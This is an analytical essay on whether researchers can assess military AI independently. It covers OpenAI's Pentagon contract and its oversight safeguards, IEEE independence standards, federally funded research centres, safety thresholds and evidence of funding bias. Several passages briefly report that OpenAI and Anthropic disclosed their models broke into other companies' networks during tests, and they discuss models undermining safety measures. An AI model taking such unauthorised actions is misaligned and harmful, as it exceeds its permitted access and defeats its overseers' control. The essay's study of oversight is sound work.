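OpenAI has a harder job, because some of its safeguards are meant to restrain the customer. The company signed its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published a defence of it the next day. It named three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

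Several safeguards are supposed to enforce these limits. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. The company controls what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that it runs and updates to check for violations. Security-cleared engineers help government staff use the system, and the contract lets OpenAI send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. OpenAI also promised to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop" to help improve the systems over time. If the government broke the terms, the company could end the contract.

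A researcher "in the loop" might review suspicious requests as they arrive, or she might read a summary once a month. OpenAI's statement does not explain which she would do, whether she can block a request, or whom she can tell if her manager ignores her. The February contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept.

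OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only system cannot power them. This may be true of a drone that must operate without a connection, but a model in the cloud could still help choose a target that a person or another machine then attacks. The contract is also looser than OpenAI's public wording. It permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Researchers inside the company would therefore have to defend a limit that OpenAI states more broadly than the contract does.

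A general cannot fire OpenAI's cleared staff, because OpenAI employs them, but the government controls their clearances. They are not independent assessors, because their employer built the system and is selling it to the Pentagon, and they need the Pentagon's permission to do their work. Senior people also move between the two organisations. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Secretary of the Army, and Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, raised the possibility of a conflict of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

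OpenAI's best defence is to compare itself with other laboratories, which it says have weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on written usage policies. A usage policy does little if nobody at the company can see how the customer uses the model. Cleared researchers at least have a chance of noticing a breach, which even a fully independent university professor would not have without clearance.

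### Forecasting the dangers of one's own products

Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they describe what might go wrong with AI models that they or their competitors have yet to release. According to the contracts, the companies are suited to this because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of upcoming technology. The Pentagon hopes to avoid surprises and reduce the risks in advance.

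Khlaaf calls the companies' claim to expertise dubious. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have included little evidence and have focused on dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also doubted that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help design the safeguards, pointing to their recent disclosures that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. She sees the conflict of interest as a political problem too, and calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies settle what counts as a risk in matters of life and death.

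The Pentagon is right that a company knows things about its next model that nobody else can know. The break-ins are an awkward example of this for both sides, because the public learned important details about them from the companies that had failed to prevent them. But the company that knows the most about a danger may not have the strongest incentive to describe it accurately. Under the same contracts, the Pentagon asks the companies to comment on its strategy for adopting AI, so a company can advise its customer on both how much AI to use and how dangerous that AI will be.

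A company's warning is more informative when it goes against the company's interests. A company that warns that its next model may leak classified data risks losing a sale, so the Pentagon should listen. But if the company warns that a rival country will soon have a dangerous model, the natural response is to buy more from that company. The forecast may still be true, but the Pentagon learns less from it when it comes from a supplier.

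Khlaaf would rather have independent assessment. In 2025 she had already criticised the Pentagon's approach to testing, saying in a news report republished by the AI Now Institute that commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones, and that officials had evidently not assessed them properly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, was more willing to rely on the companies. He told DefenseScoop that officials should have said plainly that they would work closely with all four companies to understand their testing and red teaming. The two positions are partly compatible. An independent assessor would still need the companies' knowledge of their models, and officials who understand how a company runs its tests can better challenge its forecasts.

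### What inside staff have changed

Supporters of inside work need cases in which someone not only had access but used it to make a military system safer. None of OpenAI's statement, The Intercept's reporting on the contracts, and DARPA's account of SABER describes a case in which inside safety staff stopped or altered a military deployment.

In June 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was due to launch on the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work early the next month. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that it arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing". The delay does not show that a safety researcher held the launch back, because software launches slip for many reasons. OpenAI also said that it had stayed out of classified work at first because its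 safeguards were not ready. If so, the company showed restraint before it had anyone working inside the military's programmes.

Negotiators seem to have had more visible effects than researchers. On 2 March 2026, days after signing its contract, OpenAI announced extra language in it against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the company also says it persuaded the Pentagon to drop a request for models with "minimal refusal rates", and that a government lawyer first confirmed this wording as final and later disowned it. A company can negotiate terms like these without placing researchers in a military command.

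The nuclear filter is the best-documented change, and it altered a system in use, but that system was the version of Claude that serves the public. Parnas's campaign against the Navy computer is still the better example of an insider changing a military project.

The lack of reported cases in which inside staff stopped a deployment is only weak evidence that inside work fails, because secrecy would hide many successes. If a reader starts with a 50% estimate that inside staff have stopped at least one deployment, and thinks the public would have had a 10% chance of hearing about it, then hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 47%. If the chance of hearing about it were 50%, perhaps because a company wanted the credit, the estimate should fall to about 33%.

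Successful safety work can also cause harm that a list of stopped deployments would leave out, because commanders may use a more reliable system more often. If inside researchers halve a system's error rate and commanders respond by using it three times as often, its total errors rise by half. People near the targets would be safer only if the extra uses replaced methods that would have caused more errors than that increase.

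## The case for accepting the work under conditions of independence

OpenAI's cleared researchers have access but work for the supplier, while an independent professor usually has no access. People who take the middle view want assessors to have access without a conflict of interest. They think researchers can accept military money and data as long as they are separate from those who build, buy and use the system. Decades ago, engineers who check critical software worked out much of what this separation requires.

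### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers verification and validation. Verification checks that developers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that the result does the job its users need. An annex to the 2004 edition divides an assessor's independence into three kinds (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence means that the assessors had no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools, or check any tools they share with the developers. This helps them avoid repeating the developers' mistakes. A team that trained a model on pictures of European roads may not think to test it on desert tracks, and an assessor who borrows the team's test images will miss the same fault.

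Managerial independence means the assessors belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to test, how and when. They report to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. The developers therefore can't steer them away from a weak component or hold back a bad result.

Financial independence means someone other than the developer controls the assessors' budget, so the developer can't end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

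An assessor can be managerially independent without being financially independent. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director instead of the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money from the programme.

IEEE rates five common arrangements:

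| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
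| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the same reviews as the project team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form for software at the highest of IEEE's four integrity levels, where an error could cost lives. A model that helps choose targets would normally be at that level. OpenAI's cleared researchers are at best an internal team. The standard now also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025), and NASA's software handbook uses the same three kinds of independence.

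Some evidence suggests that the separation works. Air Force representatives told the National Academies' committee that independent teams had found errors everyone else would have overlooked, and that developers took more care when such a team was present. This evidence is a customer's testimony rather than a controlled comparison. One drawback, the Air Force found, was that the further a team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived.

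The standard has a larger gap for military AI because it separates the assessor from the developer but not from the buyer, who may want the system to pass. On its Trident submarine programme, the Navy had one of its laboratories write the software and another check it, and the National Academies counted this as the classical form of independent assessment. The arrangement protects the Navy against careless work by a laboratory, but it offers less protection when the Navy itself is in a hurry, because both laboratories belong to the Navy. In 1992, NASA's headquarters used a stricter definition, under which the assessor is neither the developer nor the acquirer. The middle view requires at least that much independence, as well as independence from the commanders who will use the system.

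### The federally funded centres

The United States has permanent institutions meant to combine access with independence. The non-profits RAND and MITRE run federally funded research and development centres, which meet long-term needs that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The federal purchasing rules on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* give these centres unusual access to government data and to suppliers' proprietary data. In return, a centre must work in the public interest with "objectivity and independence", have no organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency.

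A centre may not use this access to compete with private companies, so a supplier has less reason to hide a design from a centre that is assessing it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1993), the Pentagon also may not fund a centre if one of its board members sits on the board of a for-profit Pentagon contractor, unless the Pentagon has approved the centre's policy on such conflicts.

The rules encourage long relationships, partly to attract good staff and help a centre keep its objectivity. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a rewrite of the purchasing rules, limits each agreement to five years. Before renewing one, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre and how well the centre has kept its objectivity and independence. The head of the agency then decides, so an official whom the centre has embarrassed may have a say in whether it was objective.

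The centres are well protected from industry but only poorly from their sponsors. Each must disclose its affairs to its sponsor, but the rules give it no right to disclose anything to the public.

In 2025, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which also runs such centres, abruptly lost its work supplying technical analysis to the Pentagon's operational test office. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, IDA's president told staff that a single notice had ended all of its tasks for that office, which IDA had considered an "unlikely event", and that the institute could not keep its workforce at its current size. CBS News did not link the decision to any particular finding, so the case is poor evidence of retaliation. But it shows other centres that their funding is less secure than the rules suggest, and they may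 become more careful not to offend their sponsors.

The Pentagon is also changing how it judges these institutions. In June 2026, Defense News' *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* covered a departmental review that advised against closing or merging them and recommended changing how the department funds, measures and governs them. The department has since announced a framework for measuring their performance, according to a press release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The choice of measure matters for safety work because, if a centre is scored on how quickly it gets technology to troops, a finding that delays a weapon will count against it.

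### Are the companies' tests the right tests?

An independent assessor can still run the wrong test. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and emptied it of meaning, which the paper calls "safety revisionism".

Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought society should decide how much risk to accept and engineers should only measure it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once a limit exists, engineers can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a defined setting.

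Khlaaf and Myers West find the companies' versions deficient at each step. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a target, but someone else should set the target beforehand. Other frameworks contain claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define catastrophe or specify an acceptable probability. The companies' red teaming of general-purpose models reveals little about how a model will perform in a specific military task. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Outsiders can't easily make up for these shortcomings because companies keep their models secret and the military classifies how it uses them.

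The paper gives safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed, as an example of a real threshold. These levels also show how much testing a threshold requires. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n random tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the limit, n must be large enough that this chance is at most 5% when p equals the limit.

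| Integrity level | Highest failure rate allowed | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The tests also have to resemble the conditions of real use, since a model's score on thirty thousand exam questions would not show whether it can identify vehicles in a sandstorm.

Anthropic's nuclear filter is a partial counterexample to the paper's argument, because the company tested it for one defined job and published an error rate. But its 5.2% miss rate would put it at the lowest integrity level, and nobody had said beforehand what rate would be acceptable.

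Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they call the older methods "tried-and-true". The programmers Parnas described made military software reliable by repairing it in the field. Defence standards require more than the AI companies do, but armies have not always met those standards.

The paper also treats the danger of models undermining safety measures as speculative. That view is harder to defend after the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. An engineer who lists the hazards of a military model now has to include unauthorised actions by the model, and the companies' capability tests are one of the few ways to study such actions.

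Another dispute is over what to compare AI with. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on an average. But people who live near a target also need to know whether the model will cause more deaths than the officers and methods it would replace, and they can't learn that from a fixed failure rate.

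It is also unclear how far the companies' vocabulary has changed what armies do. The paper's best evidence is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that chose "capabilities evaluation" over traditional safety methods when it assessed models like those behind ChatGPT. The paper's most serious examples are the Israeli military's targeting systems in Gaza, but there the paper blames the army for using systems it had not tested enough, and an army can make that mistake without being influenced by a company's safety framework.

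Despite these objections, a general test can't show that a model is safe for a particular mission, however good the models become. What to do about this is less settled. Khlaaf and Myers West want armed forces to keep their established standards, while an earlier post from the AI Now Institute, where both work, treated the missing evidence as grounds for a moratorium on military AI. Someone who takes the middle view can accept Starr's division of labour as a condition of the work, so that whoever measures the risk does not also decide how much of it is acceptable.

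### Seven conditions

Besides disclosure and the separation of civilian from military work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to ensure that no student or junior researcher ends up in classified work without clearly opting in. Universities could also set up boards to review a project's military implications, as they already do for biosafety and research on human subjects. Public declarations of such boundaries were once common, but the paper reports that many institutions have quietly moved away from them.

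These proposals do more to protect civilian research from the military than to protect the public from a bad assessment. In the same paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments should validate AI weapons with their own personnel, under shared international standards. This would protect military secrets and keep universities out of the work, but each military would be assessing its own weapons.

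No one source contains a full set of conditions for an outside assessor. Together they imply seven:

| Condition | What it helps to prevent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The customer buries a bad result | Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who warn about classification in universities |
| Choice of questions | The tests avoid the system's weak points | IEEE, managerial independence |
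| Reporting line outside the programme | A manager sits on a finding | IEEE, managerial independence, extended to the buyer |
| Mixed funding | The assessor can't afford to offend one customer | IEEE, financial independence, extended to the buyer |
| Protected term of office | The customer removes an assessor who finds faults | The long-term agreements of the federally funded centres |
| Second cleared reviewer | Secrecy hides the first assessor's mistakes | The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which requires an agency to have experts who can evaluate a new centre's work |
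| Disclosure | Readers don't know who paid | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |

### A contract to test a targeting model

Suppose the Pentagon offers a university laboratory $4 million over two years to test a model that picks out possible targets in drone footage for an officer to approve. The money would come from the programme office buying the model, and the footage and missions would be classified. A real laboratory would have to negotiate the same points.

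The laboratory could win the right to publish its methods and its results on unclassified images. The contract could give security officers a deadline for objections and let them remove secrets but not change conclusions. But it could not let the laboratory publish the model's error rates on real missions, because an enemy could use them to work out which disguises succeed. Outsiders need those figures most, so the contract could not secure the most important part of the right to publish.

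The laboratory should draw its test cases at random from the mission records rather than accept a selection from the programme office. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on such access before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict it if the findings are bad. The laboratory also needs the right to report that it has too little evidence to judge. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) urges regulators to accept this as a valid finding, because otherwise a company could pass by withholding information.

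Researchers may get access to the model itself more easily than in civilian work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers normally decide who may examine their models, and how researchers who probe too far risk losing access or facing legal threats. The Pentagon is a large customer and could make access a term of the sale. But some missions may be secret even from people with clearances, and the laboratory can't sample records it doesn't know exist. The contract could meet this condition only for a stated set of missions.

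Secrecy doesn't prevent an independent reporting line. The laboratory can send its report to a cleared official outside the programme office, such as the operational test director or a congressional committee staffer, on the same day it sends the report to the office. If the Pentagon refused to allow this, it would need a reason other than security, and the laboratory should be suspicious of that reason.

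**Mixed funding.** The laboratory may want the contract renewed. Suppose that a renewal is worth $2 million, and that the laboratory expects an 80% chance of getting it after a favourable report and a 30% chance after a critical one. Honest criticism then has an expected cost of:

(0.8 − 0.3) × $2 million = $1 million

If an office outside the programme made the decision, the chance after a critical report might rise to 70%, and the cost would fall to $200,000. A laboratory with many other funders could bear either loss more easily than one that depends on this contract.

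Secrecy doesn't prevent mixed funding, but research security rules limit who the other partners can be. In August 2026, the Pentagon told 30 academic institutions to audit their links with certain foreign organisations or risk losing eligibility for federal research money, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The Pentagon also can't fund fundamental research that involves a partnership with an organisation on its list, which in fiscal 2025 included 130 organisations in China, Russia and Iran. A laboratory that hoped to look even-handed by also working with a listed Chinese institute might have to choose between that institute and Pentagon funding.

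The contract can only partly meet the condition that the lead assessor's term be protected. It could name her for the full two years, commit the money in advance, and require compensation if the Pentagon ended the work early. After what happened to IDA, a laboratory would be unwise to rely on goodwill instead. But the government can still withdraw her clearance, and she would then keep her title and salary but lose access to the data.

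The public can't check secret work, so a second reviewer with a clearance has to. The benefit depends on how differently the two reviewers work. In the earlier example, a customer-friendly assessor passed 60% of unsafe systems, or 180 out of 300. If a second, equally friendly assessor made its errors independently, both would pass only 36%, or 108. If the second used the first one's test images and shared all of its blind spots, the number would still be 180. The contract can fully meet this condition if the second reviewer comes from another institution, builds separate tests, and does not owe the appointment to the programme office.

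The laboratory could disclose who is paying, how much, and on what terms, though it may have to leave out the name of the system. It should put its guarantees of independence in an unclassified document from the start, since the government blacked out the whole oversight section of OpenAI's contract before releasing it. Staff should also declare any shares they own in the supplier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Political loyalty is harder to deal with, because an assessor may not recognise it in herself and can't get rid of it as she could by selling shares.

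The laboratory would also need an error threshold before it started. If a senior official outside the programme ruled that the model may wrongly mark civilian vehicles as targets in no more than 1% of cases, the laboratory could plan for at least 299 random cases involving civilian vehicles. Without this limit, the programme office could look at the results first and then declare them good enough.

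The laboratory might reasonably give way on the name of the system or on some of the publication rights, because the military has a real secret to protect. But it should not sign without the outside reporting line and the second reviewer. Both are compatible with secrecy, and without them the programme office could be the only reader of a report that the model mistakes farmers for fighters.

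## Whether military funding changes what researchers ask and find

Contract conditions protect an assessor from interference by a funder, but how often funders interfere, and with what effect, is a separate question. A funder can change research by choosing which questions to fund and by influencing how researchers design their studies and which results they report. A careful reader of a published study may spot a weak design or a missing result, but will not notice which questions went unfunded.

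### The Pentagon's calls for proposals

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals, in which it tells academics what research it hopes to fund. They started with 46,175 calls from late 2007 to late 2023 in the US government's public grants database. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents.

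To help decide which documents to read closely, they built a searchable database and ran a topic model, a statistical program that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. They also grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, to follow a programme over time. They traced three programmes that the Pentagon classes as basic research and read a selection of DARPA calls that mention AI.

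These calls tend to attach a military purpose to "basic research". The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research and quotes the Pentagon's definition of basic research as study with no specific application in mind. But it also requires the work to be "related to long-term national security needs", and its aims include training students for the defence workforce. In a call to historically black colleges, the Army asks for research on lidar and suggests a use "in support of field artillery targeting".

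Widder and colleagues object that the word "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about how armies will use their work, which is a form of the complicity argument. The calls also matter for independence, because applicants improve their chances by describing a problem the way the Pentagon does. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems, and most of the topic was about using brain research to inspire new AI. A neuroscientist who wanted to treat patients would have found it harder to write a proposal that fit the later calls.

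Many calls also praise a method and then name a shortcoming for researchers to fix, a formula that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". For example, a 2021 call praised the success of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at games such as chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. In safety research, this formula favours proposals to fix repairable faults, such as making a targeting model more reliable, over proposals to find out whether anyone could ever justify relying on the model. Parnas answered that second kind of question about the missile shield without being asked.

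The Pentagon has also paid for research into serious failures. In a 2018 funding call, it referred to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Several calls barred applicants from using deep learning, and in 2020 another warned that small disturbances could easily defeat such systems. These warnings suggest that the Pentagon did not want only good news. From about 2020, its calls expressed more confidence in AI, although Widder and colleagues saw no clear public battlefield success to explain the change. In a 2022 call on assured AI, DARPA described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". Researchers who answered that call might still have found reasons for distrust, but DARPA treated trust as a step towards using the systems.

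A call for proposals shows what an agency hoped to get, but not which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. An academic can add a paragraph about the battlefield and then do the research she had already planned. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the awarded contracts would deepen their work. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the Pentagon steers researchers more than a civilian agency does. They read selected documents closely instead of counting across the whole collection, so they cannot give the share of basic research calls that mention weapons or war.

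It is also hard to tell whether the Pentagon steers researchers or follows them. When it revised a 2013 call for social science research, it changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then popular with computer scientists. Other calls took up new techniques soon after academics did. If the Pentagon mostly adopts topics researchers already like, its money may lead to more work on them without changing the topics much.

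An earlier study by Gururaja, Widder and others, which Widder and colleagues cite, offers somewhat more direct evidence. It found that the Pentagon changed the course and culture of research on language processing when it moved from patient funding to benchmarks, standard tests that give each system a score. Benchmarks affect how research is designed as well as what it studies, because they define success in advance. Similarly, in a 2019 call for research on coping with novelty in an "open world", DARPA asked for demonstrations in a simulation with standardised inputs and outputs, which Widder and colleagues argue is still a closed world.

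Universities are better protected against funders interfering with results than against funders influencing which questions researchers ask. Carnegie Mellon University, where Gururaja works, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. Its policy normally requires that researchers be free to publish this work, but it makes exceptions and allows restricted research in semi-autonomous units. Gururaja discloses that military funding partly supports his work, though not this study, and that funding evidently did not stop him from publishing a criticism of it.

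### What company money does to medical research

Medical researchers have much better evidence on design and reporting because they have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with others. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

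The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 1.27 times as common in company-funded studies as in others. If 60 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 company-funded studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
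| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Cochrane rated the evidence on favourable results as moderate quality and the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

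On most standard checks for bias, the companies' studies were no worse than the others, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives the treatment. Cochrane concluded that company funding introduces a bias that the standard checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways this can happen, including the framing of the question, the analysis of the data, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company could run an otherwise flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor.

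Part of the gap might have a more innocent cause. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. Suppose that 70% of the drugs in company trials work, compared with 50% in other trials, and that every trial, whoever pays, favours 90% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. The shares of favourable results are then:

company trials: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%

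other trials: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

The ratio is about 1.25, close to Cochrane's figure, even though nobody in this invented example is biased. But a better choice of drugs would not explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often. That finding suggests a difference in how researchers write up their work.

Animal research on statins, a class of heart drugs, more clearly separates funding's link to results from its link to conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 experiments and found that studies without company money reported larger benefits. However, 18 of 19 company-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others. A reader who looked only at the measured effects would have missed this difference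 in conclusions, though the sample is small and the difference could be due to chance.

More recent evidence offers some support for mixed funding, one of the conditions an independent assessor might ask for. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that combined industry money with other funding. This does not prove that adding a second funder reduces bias, because companies may seek partners for different kinds of trials than the ones they fund alone. Trials with a publicly available protocol, the plan researchers write beforehand, favoured the sponsor no less often than those without one.

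### How far this applies to a military funder

A drug company wants to sell its drug, but an army has to rely on the system it buys, so it has reason to want failures found. This difference is a reason not to apply Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 directly to military research.

Funders of military-linked safety research have different interests. A supplier that pays for tests of its own model is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for trials of its own drug. The programme office buying the model makes no profit from it, but its managers may be judged on whether they deliver it on time. A research agency can use a newly discovered fault to justify its next programme, so it might be biased towards finding problems, at least ones that look fixable.

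A funder's interest in studying a failure can also depend on whom it would hurt. A commander urgently needs to know if a drone may crash into his own troops. He may be less eager to pay for a study of how often it misidentifies civilians, especially if the results could restrict how he uses it. Widder and colleagues describe a 2010 DARPA call for proposals for a camera that could predict people's actions, for instance that a boy approaching a soldier with an object would hand it over. They point out that in a real operation the soldier might shoot the child.

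The medical evidence is also mostly about clinical trials, which test a finished product on patients. Some AI safety research evaluates finished systems, but much of it is closer to laboratory science, where there is less evidence about the effects of funding. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* noted that these effects had been studied less in medical laboratory research than in clinical trials, but called the laboratory evidence "not reassuring".

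### Psychologists and interrogation

The American Psychological Association (APA) gave the Pentagon what it wanted with almost no direct funding at stake, according to an investigation the association commissioned. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) examined how the APA decided whether psychologists could help interrogate prisoners held by the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The investigators, all lawyers at Sidley Austin, reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people.

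In June 2005, the association convened a task force to write ethical guidelines. The association's staff had first recommended ten members, four of them from the military or the Pentagon. Six of the final panel's nine voting members were Pentagon officials or contractors, although about 70% of the 111 nominees came from outside the military and government. When the selection committee met, it had a letter in which an Army psychologist at Guantánamo Bay named five of those six.

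The task force met for three days and concluded that psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations. Its report banned any involvement in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment but did not define these terms, even though the government was then known to define torture very narrowly. An early draft had also prohibited methods that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. A Pentagon official on the panel handwrote replacement wording, and the final report omitted the prohibition. The association's board adopted the report in an emergency session less than a week later.

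Hoffman and colleagues concluded that American Psychological Association officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to produce guidelines no stricter than the Pentagon's own. They found that the association's officials mainly wanted to win the Pentagon's favour. For the next three years, the association's ethics director regularly cleared its positions and public statements with a senior Army psychologist.

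Although this was rule-making rather than a scientific study, the Pentagon influenced it in the same three ways. One member asked whether anyone could enforce ethical rules in classified work, and the association's president-elect quickly rebuffed her. The choice of members made one outcome much more likely, as a biased test design does in a study. Afterwards, the association publicly described the guidelines as strict protections for human rights, a description the investigators called misleading. A military body that sets the acceptable error rate for a targeting model could repeat each of these steps without altering any test data.

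The investigators also searched the association's accounts for signs that the Pentagon had bought its cooperation, and found no significant or unusual payments. Defence and security agencies gave it no grants from 2004 to 2006. They paid it $57,254 for advertising in 2006, less than 0.05% of its revenue of about $120 million.

The Pentagon's influence came from what it could do for psychology as a profession. It employed large numbers of psychologists, paid for research around the country, and had run a project that trained some psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs. It was also deciding how large a role psychologists would have in interrogations. Courthouse News' *Report Finds Feds Colluding on Psych Ethics* quotes the investigators, who called the Pentagon a "rich, powerful uncle" to the association. Requiring the association to disclose its military grants would therefore not have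 revealed this influence. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be future contracts, security clearances, or jobs for its students.

The lawyers who ran the investigation had no security clearances and could not compel testimony. They found no evidence that association officials knew of the harsh interrogation programme, but wrote that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out more.

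Three retired military psychologists sued for defamation, claiming that the report falsely accused them of promoting torture. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals panel revived it on 15 May 2026 and the defendants asked the full court to rehear it, according to *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023), a case summary that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has since updated. The panel did not rule on whether the report was accurate. In a brief supporting the defendants, the Reporters Committee (2026) said the panel had asked whether a reasonable juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the report.

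### The scientists who judged the bombing

Researchers with military ties sometimes give the military unwelcome answers. In 1966, the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, told it in a secret study that Rolling Thunder, its bombing campaign against North Vietnam, was not working. The history site Rolling Thunder Remembered discusses the study in a post titled *RIPPLE SALVO… #203… ROLLING THUNDER GETS A…. D+…*.

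The scientists were not neutral, since they were advising one side in a war. But when they assessed whether the bombing worked, they told their customer, the Pentagon, something it had every reason to dislike. The Pentagon seems to have kept consulting them. The contents list of *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, a volume of the Department of Defense's classified history of the war, includes another Jason study among the new studies of late 1967. It also includes headings for an escalation of the bombing and for "More Targets". The scientists apparently kept their access after delivering bad news, but they could not make the Pentagon act on it.

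The public could not either. The Pentagon Papers were also secret, and Americans learned they existed only from newspaper reports in June 1971, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recounted in its own study of the bombing.

The two cases may differ because the work had different purposes. The psychologists' guidelines were partly a response to bad press, and the association wanted them to reassure people. The Jasons were advising officials in secret, so they had no outside audience to persuade and one less motive for spin. If that explains the difference, a secret assessment of a military AI system could be more candid than a public one but help the people the system endangers less. Two cases are too few to establish this, and both are unusual because outsiders eventually learned about them.

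### A study that could settle the matter

None of this evidence compares military-funded AI safety research with AI safety research funded by others. Experiments on how readers react to disclosed funding would not show whether the funder changed a finding, because they measure only whether readers believe it.

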